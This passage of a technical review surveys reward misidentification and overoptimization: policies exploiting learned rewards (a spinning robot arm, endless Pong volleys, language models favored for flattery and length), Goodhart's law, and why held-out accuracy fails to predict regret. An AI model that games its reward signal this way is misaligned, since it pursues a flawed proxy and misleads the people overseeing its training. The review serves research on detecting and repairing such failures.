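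More data helped in some tasks but not others. Increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but the rate in Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, the largest dataset gave the highest test accuracy but the lowest true return (−42.7, against −13.3 with the smallest dataset), although the success rate rose from 4% to 10%. HalfCheetah was an exception. With the two larger datasets, the policy trained on the true reward scored about as high under the learned reward as the policy trained on the learned reward, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

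### What makes misidentification more likely

The spinning arm results from features that play no part in the true reward. Reacher's true reward depends on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the network also receives joint angles and angular velocities. In the training data, faster rotation correlates with slightly higher reward. The learned reward therefore gives angular velocity a small positive weight, and the policy gets a large score by spinning the arm much faster than any in the data. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features, performance improved drastically, and the more distractors they left in, the worse the policy performed, in an almost linear relationship. Removing distractors did not help on Feeding, where the main error involves the spoon's position, a feature that the true reward does use.

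Label noise also hurt performance more than its amount would suggest. One simulated person chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities and mislabeled only about 2.7% to 2.9% of the comparisons. Another skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Policies trained on rewards learned from either person's labels did far worse than those trained with perfect labels, even though the rewards' test accuracy was as high or higher. Performance also fell when the simulated person gave less weight to early events or erred at random 10% of the time. Larger networks did not reliably help, and performance improved steadily with network size only on Feeding with the largest dataset.

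Hiding a relevant feature did the most striking damage. In a separate comparison on Feeding, a policy trained on a learned reward with all the relevant features succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without the features describing the food, the reward network relied on the spoon's distance from the mouth and on irrelevant joint movements, and success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn what the person wanted but not to perform the task.

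Giving the reward network all the relevant information may not be enough either. Scratching requires touching the right spot, moving a minimum distance between contacts and not pressing too hard. The network's inputs included the positions and forces needed to determine whether these conditions were met, but more data, more capacity and perfect labels all failed to produce a policy that scratches. Adding one input that records whether a scratch has occurred improved performance drastically. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns simple correlations involving a few variables before it learns a rule in which many variables matter only in certain contexts.

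### Two attempts at a repair

The bad policies visit state-action pairs unlike those in the reward's training data, so an obvious remedy is to penalize them for doing so. In an appendix, Tien and colleagues trained a discriminator, a network that distinguishes state-action pairs in the training data from those a policy visits while optimizing the reward. Its output estimates the KL divergence between the two distributions. They subtracted this estimate from the learned reward, with weights from 0.01 to 10, and trained new policies.

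No penalty weight helped, and the exploitation got worse. They explain that the penalty gives the policy another degree of freedom to exploit. The discriminator was also a frozen network trained on a limited set of behavior, so it could be wrong about new behavior, just as the reward was. If it classified some strange movement as familiar, the policy could gain from that error too. This result is evidence against using a frozen, learned estimate of the divergence. It is much weaker evidence about penalties calculated directly from two policies' action probabilities, because these don't add a second network that the policy can exploit.

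Tien and colleagues also tried asking for new preferences. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old trajectories, and trained the reward and the policy a little further. The test error stayed very low, but the true return and success rate stayed poor. This is surprising, because comparisons involving a spinning arm should lower the learned reward for spinning. But they describe the experiment as a preliminary exploration, and it does not show whether there were too few new labels or whether the continued training failed to change what the network had already learned.

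### Choosing comparisons that separate the features

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, asked whether better use of a fixed set of trajectories could prevent the same failure. They built six small grid tasks, each with a deliberate correlation. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell, and the water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. Since good trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, but the agent can calm the water anywhere by standing still. In the other three, the goal is usually in one place or the key the agent must collect is usually yellow. Trajectories with low returns made up at most 10% of the data, to imitate settings where failures are rare because they have serious consequences.

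The proposed remedy, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), changes which comparisons the person makes. The reward network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, which shows where its reward estimates are uncertain. IMPEC picks the trajectory whose rank would reduce this uncertainty most, and the person places it in a ranked list, as one would sort a hand of cards. Each placement also implies preferences the person did not state, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Standard preference learning was given the same number of human comparisons but used randomly chosen pairs.

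| Task | True return, standard | True return, IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal position varies | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC has the better average in every task, but with five seeds per task, only one difference is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Most of the gap comes from how often runs learn the spurious goal outright. In a larger test with 25 seeds, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with the standard method, a difference that could still be due to chance (p = 0.082). With random comparisons, some runs still failed at 900 preference pairs, six times the number IMPEC started from. Results became as consistent as IMPEC's only at ten times that starting number.

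Both routes depend on recorded trajectories that break the correlation. A trajectory in which the agent stops away from the goal shows calm water without success, and IMPEC can make better use of the person's limited time by ranking it. In the mopping example, no recorded clip separates wetness from cleanliness, so no choice of comparisons could determine $w_2$. Chen and colleagues kept label noise fairly low, and they warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to it. One misplaced trajectory in the ranked list would produce many incorrect preferences.

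### The same confusion in demonstrations

Research on copying demonstrations without learning a reward described this problem first. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained to predict the driver's actions from images can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts recorded driving well, but on the road the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the car fails to stop for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard improves the policy, even though it removes information.

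"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" shows in five control tasks that adding the expert's previous action to a policy's input can make the policy perform worse. All policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the held-out error and the score. The paper also cites an earlier driving simulation in which adding the car's past positions improved predictions of the expert's actions but raised the average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5, though the counts varied widely.

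Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of the input features, then try different subsets in the environment and keep the one with the highest return. The search took tens of episodes in the simpler tasks. It requires either the true return or an expert to query, and fixed data provide neither. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids both requirements by assuming that the misleading feature is the previous action, which allows training from recorded data alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, find misleading features by varying the state in which the system starts. Their method needs no expert answers or rewards, but it requires control over the system.

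IRL with live interaction can sometimes correct this mistake too. When the mopping robot's weights are both 0.5, its policy pours water. The demonstrator's features are (1, 1) per step and the policy's are (0, 5). Maximum-entropy IRL changes each weight in proportion to the demonstrator's value minus the policy's, so with a step size of 0.1 the weights become 0.6 and 0.1. Pouring now earns 0.5 per step and mopping earns 0.7, so the robot goes back to mopping.

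This correction relies on the robot's ability to change how wet the floor gets. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied features that the robot cannot control. They used Ho and Ermon's method to train a simulated arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. The method rewards the policy for behavior that a discriminator classifies as a demonstration. A strengthened version reached a return of about 165 out of 200, but only about 30 when there were two irrelevant blocks on the table.

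The discriminator had memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It could identify those demonstrations perfectly from these positions alone, and it classified 25 new human demonstrations as the robot's own behavior. The method did much better when the robot's training episodes began with block positions taken from the demonstrations, which confirms that the positions caused the problem. The problem gets worse as the robot improves, because the more its lifting resembles the human's, the more the discriminator has to rely on other differences to tell them apart.

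Żołna and colleagues trained the discriminator so that it could not distinguish the two sources by the first 10 frames of an episode, before any lifting has begun. The return with extra blocks rose to about 180. *SeMAIL* (2023) describes the same problem with moving video backgrounds and addresses it by separating the body performing the task from the rest of the image. In these experiments, the faulty reward mostly gave the policy no useful guidance, whereas the frozen rewards in Tien and colleagues' tasks guided it firmly toward bad behavior.

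### Length, lists and flattery in language reward models

In the preference data behind language reward models, the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in style as well as quality. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they compared four reward models' scores on 100 pairs of answers with the majority vote of three people.

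Overall, the reward models and several language models used as judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Disagreement was much lower for lists, about 15%, because people liked them too. The reward models favored flattering answers that agreed with the user no more than people did, but the language-model judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

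The training data explain part of this. When only one of two answers used jargon, labelers chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. A small imbalance like the one for jargon can come from other qualities of the same answers. But reward models seem to amplify such imbalances. Over the five features, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The direction of a bias also depends on the data. In tests on mathematics, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave longer answers markedly lower scores.

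Most remedies add training pairs in which the correlated features occur separately, which the mopping data lacked. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to add one of the biases, then trained the reward model to keep ranking them below the chosen answers. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not been overrating these features and the new pairs caused the models to underrate them. This method therefore requires knowing which features a reward model overrates and by how much.

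Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid that requirement. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one of them better or worse. These pairs train the reward model to respond to those qualities. To train it to ignore other features, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so their remaining differences should not affect the score. In the mopping example, the first kind of pair would raise $w_1$ and the second would push $w_2$ toward zero, without anyone having to identify wetness as the problem.

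With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, from 79.1% to 85.5%. When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 judged the new model's choice better than a standard reward model's in 44.8% of comparisons and worse in 21.9%. Choosing among 32 answers optimizes against the reward far less strongly than training a policy does, so this result doesn't show how well the reward would hold up under stronger optimization. The method also remained somewhat sensitive to wording. When the researchers altered the benchmark's texts without changing their meaning, one version's accuracy still fell by about 20%, compared with 21.5% for an earlier method.

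A newer approach rewards answers for their connection to the question instead of adding pairs. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from an answer. Praise or filler in an answer should make the question harder to recover, and the decoder ranked the original answer above a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time. Using the decoder's error as an extra training signal raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder did no better than chance at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, so it measures relevance and not overall quality. Relevance can also differ from what people want, because a refusal to answer a harmful question can look off-topic while a dangerous answer looks relevant. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the signal off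 when it conflicts too strongly with the human label.

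## Optimizing a frozen reward: learned score up, true score down

Optimizing a flawed reward can still improve a policy for a while. Early in training, most changes that raise the learned score also raise the true score, because a reward fitted to sensible data usually gives competent behavior a higher score than incompetent behavior. Once the policy is competent, further gains in the learned score come increasingly from the reward's errors. The true score then peaks and falls while the learned score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only the learned score cannot tell that the policy is getting worse.

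### Atari agents trained on a frozen reward

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the game score. Each agent first imitated human demonstrations, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a program made the comparisons according to the game score. The largest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest at a decreasing rate over 50 million steps. The researchers blacked out the score display so that the reward model could not use it.

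They then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch, again for 50 million steps. The new agent had the finished reward model from the start, but it did not do significantly better in any game than agents that trained while the reward was still being updated, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Training curves from one run of each of these three games show the learned return rising as the game score falls sharply.

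Before optimization, the learned reward in most games had tracked the game score reasonably well over stretches of 1,000 steps of a successful agent's behavior. It was less precise over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues say this makes a reward exploitable in games where an agent can take advantage of bad timing. For example, if a network rewards approaching a treasure as well as taking it, an agent may earn more learned reward by approaching it repeatedly. Comparisons also give little information about the size of a reward, since a clip worth 100 points beats a clip worth 10 just as a clip worth 11 does. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips are ties.

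The offline test by Christiano and colleagues a year earlier, which produced the endless Pong volleys, had a larger gap in its data. Its 700 comparisons for each simulated robot and about 5,000 for each Atari game all came from an agent that was still acting more or less at random. Ibarz and colleagues trained their frozen rewards on labels collected throughout a successful agent's training, but new agents still exploited three of them. McKinney and colleagues' two-room experiment failed in the same way. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen feedback, so they recommend collecting labels throughout training.

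### Measuring the curve in language models

Finding the peak precisely takes far more human judgments than researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model's answers against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

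They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the learned reward picks one. In reinforcement learning, the learned reward trains the language model itself. For both methods they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the initial one by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between them. For best-of-$n$, they calculated the divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the initial policy's average score set to zero, the true score followed

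$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly the gain gives out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They arrived at the reinforcement learning formula by trying several forms, and it probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

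The best-of-$n$ curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Take $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.16$ as illustrative values, and let the learned score rise by 1 for each unit of $d$ (the measured learned scores were roughly, though not exactly, linear):

| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
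| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

The true score peaks at about 1,400 answers and then declines slowly. Returning it to zero would take about 200 billion answers, because each additional unit of KL divergence requires nearly three times as many. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each training step starts from the policy the previous one produced. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a height of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so the peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 28 and raises its height from 1.09 to 1.59.

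Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true scores of policies optimized against them peaked later and higher. The best-of-$n$ coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit reward models of every size, and only $\beta$ varied.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, while training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially. Above the threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced its decline, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data.

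A larger policy did not exploit the reward any faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes. The KL divergence at the peak doesn't transfer between optimization methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ to make the same progress. A penalty on the divergence had much the same effect on the true score as stopping training early.

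### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods train a language model directly on preferences. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. An answer's implicit reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. The policy has no frozen reward model to exploit, which is a reason to expect the true score not to decline.

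In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants called IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven different limits on how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset. As the limits loosened, this win rate rose and then fell. Runs with the loosest limits did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and got worse from there. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

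The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The results therefore support the rise and fall more strongly than they support this particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to answers missing from the data. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting model gives each a probability of one third, and the data contain two labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A model that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.5% each and puts 99% on C, which nobody judged. In a small artificial task with a single labeled comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.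 Because the policy and the implicit reward are the same network here, an extrapolation error changes the policy's behavior directly, without any search for high scores.

### How the number of comparisons limits the peak

More recent work has found the pattern again with newer models. In Bukharin and colleagues' 2025 simulation, a policy's true quality also peaked before training ended. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the dependence on data that had resisted a formula in 2022. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each question makes a random fraction $p$ of all answers relevant. They proved that with $M$ comparisons and an average KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve on the starting policy's average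 true reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The part with $M$ comes from the same bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, that applies to the highest of $n$ random reward errors. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the question, and the labels contain no information about any other answer. A policy can do no better than find the highest of those relevant draws. If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%. The part with $K$ matches the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues observed before the peak. Together, the two parts suggest letting $K$ grow in proportion to the logarithm of $M$, since a larger $K$ adds no gain and risks exploitation.

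In this model, scarce data limit how much the true score improves but do not by themselves lower it. Aouad and colleagues' proof uses a learned reward that assigns each answer its average true reward given the labels, so an answer missing from the data gets the overall average. Every policy's expected learned score then equals its expected true score, so stronger optimization can't lower the true score. The true score can decline only if the learned reward rates some answers higher than the evidence justifies, as networks do when they extrapolate.

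Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest average true score that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when random errors changed about a third of the labels. A line in $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, so the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the larger ones with noise-free labels. Reweighting the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning gave similar results, but they did not train any policy on the rewards.

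### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true reward of an answer with learned reward $c$ is then

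$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a learned reward of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. The learned score exaggerates the gain, but the true score still rises with it, so this kind of noise can't make the true score peak. Gao and colleagues see this effect in the gap between the slope of the learned score and $\alpha$. In the table above, the slope is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, so a fifth of the apparent initial gain is regressional loss.

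Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to a region where the relation between the learned and true rewards no longer holds. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, for example, but not at ten times the usual length. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the decline and of the $\beta$ term, although they did not test the causes separately. Extremal Goodhart also best describes the Pong volleys, the three failed Atari games and the probability that DPO gives to unjudged answers.

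In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with good behavior but doesn't cause it, so increasing the feature does not increase the true reward. Tien and colleagues' spinning arm began as a causal failure and became an extremal one once its speed left the range of the data. Length is a similar feature in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so length can't have been the only cause.

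Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models incapable of this and warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can. The Atari agents, which improved by trial and error, give no evidence of it either.

### Would people see the same decline?

In the language-model experiments, another model (the gold model) supplied the true score, so the decline might come from that model's errors. If a policy drifts toward strange text, the gold model could become unreliable, and a falling gold score would then not mean that people like the answers less. This objection does not apply to Atari, where the game computes the true score.

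For language models, the error could be in either direction. Gao and colleagues tested the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural vulnerability, with a learned score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model rated the pothole above the correct answer, as did the learned reward. Where the two models share a mistake, the gold score doesn't fall and the experiment misses the exploitation. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' errors are substantially correlated. The summarization experiments are less exposed to this problem, because people provided the training labels and a different model scored the summaries, but they did not include new human ratings of the optimized summaries.

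Real labelers also make mistakes that a simulated judge does not. Ibarz and colleagues ran some of their Atari experiments with human labelers, who mislabeled 5% to 10% of the comparisons. The resulting rewards failed to match the game score in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, even though the labelers kept adding labels throughout training. In Breakout and Pong, the labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes earn more learned reward by missing the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive.

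## Why held-out accuracy does not predict the optimized policy

Before training a policy, developers usually test the learned reward on held-out data. For rewards learned from preferences, the standard measure is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward scores the preferred behavior higher. Tien and colleagues' Reacher reward was 96.6% accurate, yet the arm trained on it rarely reached its target.

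### From reward error to regret

Let $V_r(\pi)$ be the average reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns under reward $r$, weighting each state-action pair by the policy's occupancy measure. This is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward $r$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the optimizer returns for the learned reward $\hat r$. Adding and subtracting each policy's learned score splits the regret per step into three parts:

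$$V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{V_r(\pi^*) - V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)}_{\text{error on the best policy}} + \underbrace{V_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimization gap}} + \underbrace{V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - V_r(\hat\pi)}_{\text{error on the optimized policy}}$$

If the optimizer has found the policy with the highest learned score, the optimization gap is zero or negative and can be dropped. Each error term is a weighted sum of differences between the two rewards, so it can't exceed the same sum of absolute differences:

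$$V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\hat\pi) \le \sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi^*}(s,a)\,|r - \hat r| + \sum_{s,a} \rho^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\,|r - \hat r|$$

A held-out test measures neither sum. It averages the error over the data, $\varepsilon = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,|r - \hat r|$, where $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the data that a pair makes up. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ connects the two:

$$\sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,|r - \hat r| = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\rho^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,\mu(s,a)\,|r - \hat r| \le C_\pi\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{\rho^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

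Here $C_\pi$ is the concentrability coefficient of policy $\pi$, and the regret per step is at most $(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\varepsilon$. The coefficient is 1 for a policy that visits every pair as often as it appears in the data. It is at least 50 for a policy that spends half its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data. If the policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the regret.

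A developer can estimate $\varepsilon$ from held-out data, and $C_{\pi^*}$ is probably moderate if the demonstrators behave nearly as well as possible. But $C_{\hat\pi}$ depends on a policy that doesn't exist before optimization. That policy depends on the errors in $\hat r$, because the search favors pairs that $\hat r$ overrates. Before optimization, the developer can only bound $C_{\hat\pi}$ by its worst case over all policies the optimizer might return, and this bound is usually enormous.

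Best-of-$n$ sampling is an exception. It chooses any given answer with at most $n$ times that answer's original probability, so the coefficient is at most $n$ if the test answers come from the same language model.

### An error in one state per thousand

Suppose one state makes up 0.1% of the data. Its true reward is −1 and its learned reward is 1. The learned reward is exact everywhere else. The best policy under the true reward avoids this state and earns 0.9 per step.

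The average error on the data is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The probability that neither of two randomly drawn states is the faulty one is 0.999², or about 99.8%. About two of 1,000 held-out comparisons would therefore be wrong, which is easy to mistake for careless labeling.

If a policy can reach the faulty state quickly and stay there, it earns a learned reward of 1 per step, more than the 0.9 available elsewhere. Its true reward is −1 per step, so its regret is 1.9 per step, or 19 in total return with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the derivation above, the error on the best policy is 0, the optimization gap is −0.1 and the error on the optimized policy is 2. The coefficient $C_{\hat\pi}$ is 1,000, so the bound on the optimized policy's error is 1,000 × 0.002 = 2, which equals the actual error.

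Now suppose the environment keeps moving the policy out of the faulty state, so that no policy can spend more than 1% of its time there. The regret is then at most 0.02 per step. The learned reward and its test accuracy are the same in both environments.

### Distances between reward functions

Average error can also be too pessimistic. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it makes the error large, and potential shaping can do the same. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, 2021) that ignores such changes. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

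$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for independent random draws, with $S$ and $S'$ from the same distribution of states. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. Every term containing $\Phi$ cancels in the standard form, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1 - \text{correlation})/2}$. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. The distance is therefore 0 for rewards that differ only in these harmless ways and 1 for exact opposites.

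The result still depends on which states the comparison samples. Suppose the correct rewards in the example above are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The correlation is 0.97 and the distance is 0.12 if the comparison samples states as often as they appear in the data, but the correlation falls to −0.67 and the distance rises to 0.91 if it samples the faulty state half the time. A developer would know to sample the faulty state that often only if they already knew which states the policy would visit.

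EPIC's independent draws also include impossible moves, such as mopping the kitchen and ending up in the study. A learned reward's output on such moves is arbitrary, but it still affects the distance. Wulfe and colleagues' dynamics-aware successor uses a model of the environment to predict the next states, so the comparison mostly covers moves that can happen, but someone still has to choose the states and actions.

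Wen, Lou and colleagues note in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) that distances of this kind come with bounds on regret but assume access to the true reward. Developers who train language models on human preferences can't compute that reward, so they use accuracy instead.

### How closely policies follow accuracy

Wen and colleagues used a simulation to measure how a reward model's accuracy relates to the performance of the policy optimized against it. They trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured accuracy on RewardBench and then optimized a policy against the learned reward. They divided that policy's gain in true score by the gain from optimizing the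 true reward directly.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) run without a KL penalty. The paper calls this relation weak, although many researchers would call correlations of that size moderate or strong. The more serious problem is that rewards with similar accuracy led to policies with quite different regrets. The random label flips also didn't target any particular kind of answer, so accuracy might be an even weaker predictor for a reward model that badly overrates one kind.

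The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the optimized policy. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred answer ranked near the top under the true reward and the rejected answer ranked in the middle. For best-of-$n$, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so its policy writes higher-ranking answers. Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

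Accuracy would be enough if regressional Goodhart, with its independent, normally distributed noise, were the only problem. An accuracy of $q$ would then imply that a fraction

$$\sin^2\big(\pi(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

of any gain in learned score is real. This fraction is one half at 75% accuracy and about 0.90 at 90%. Wen and colleagues calculated the same relation numerically and found best-of-$n$ results that did not fit it. With one reward model as the true reward, stronger optimization hardly lowered the true score. With another, the true score declined for nearly all the learned rewards, including some with similar accuracy. The rewards' errors must therefore have been more than independent noise.

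In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better language models than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models for between 2 and 5,730 steps to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers to ambiguous questions. Accuracy on factuality, for example, ranged from 64% to 77%. They then used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, against these reward models, and stopped each run when the policy's KL divergence passed a threshold. The best policies came from reward models of intermediate accuracy. They attribute this result to overfitting in the most accurate reward models.

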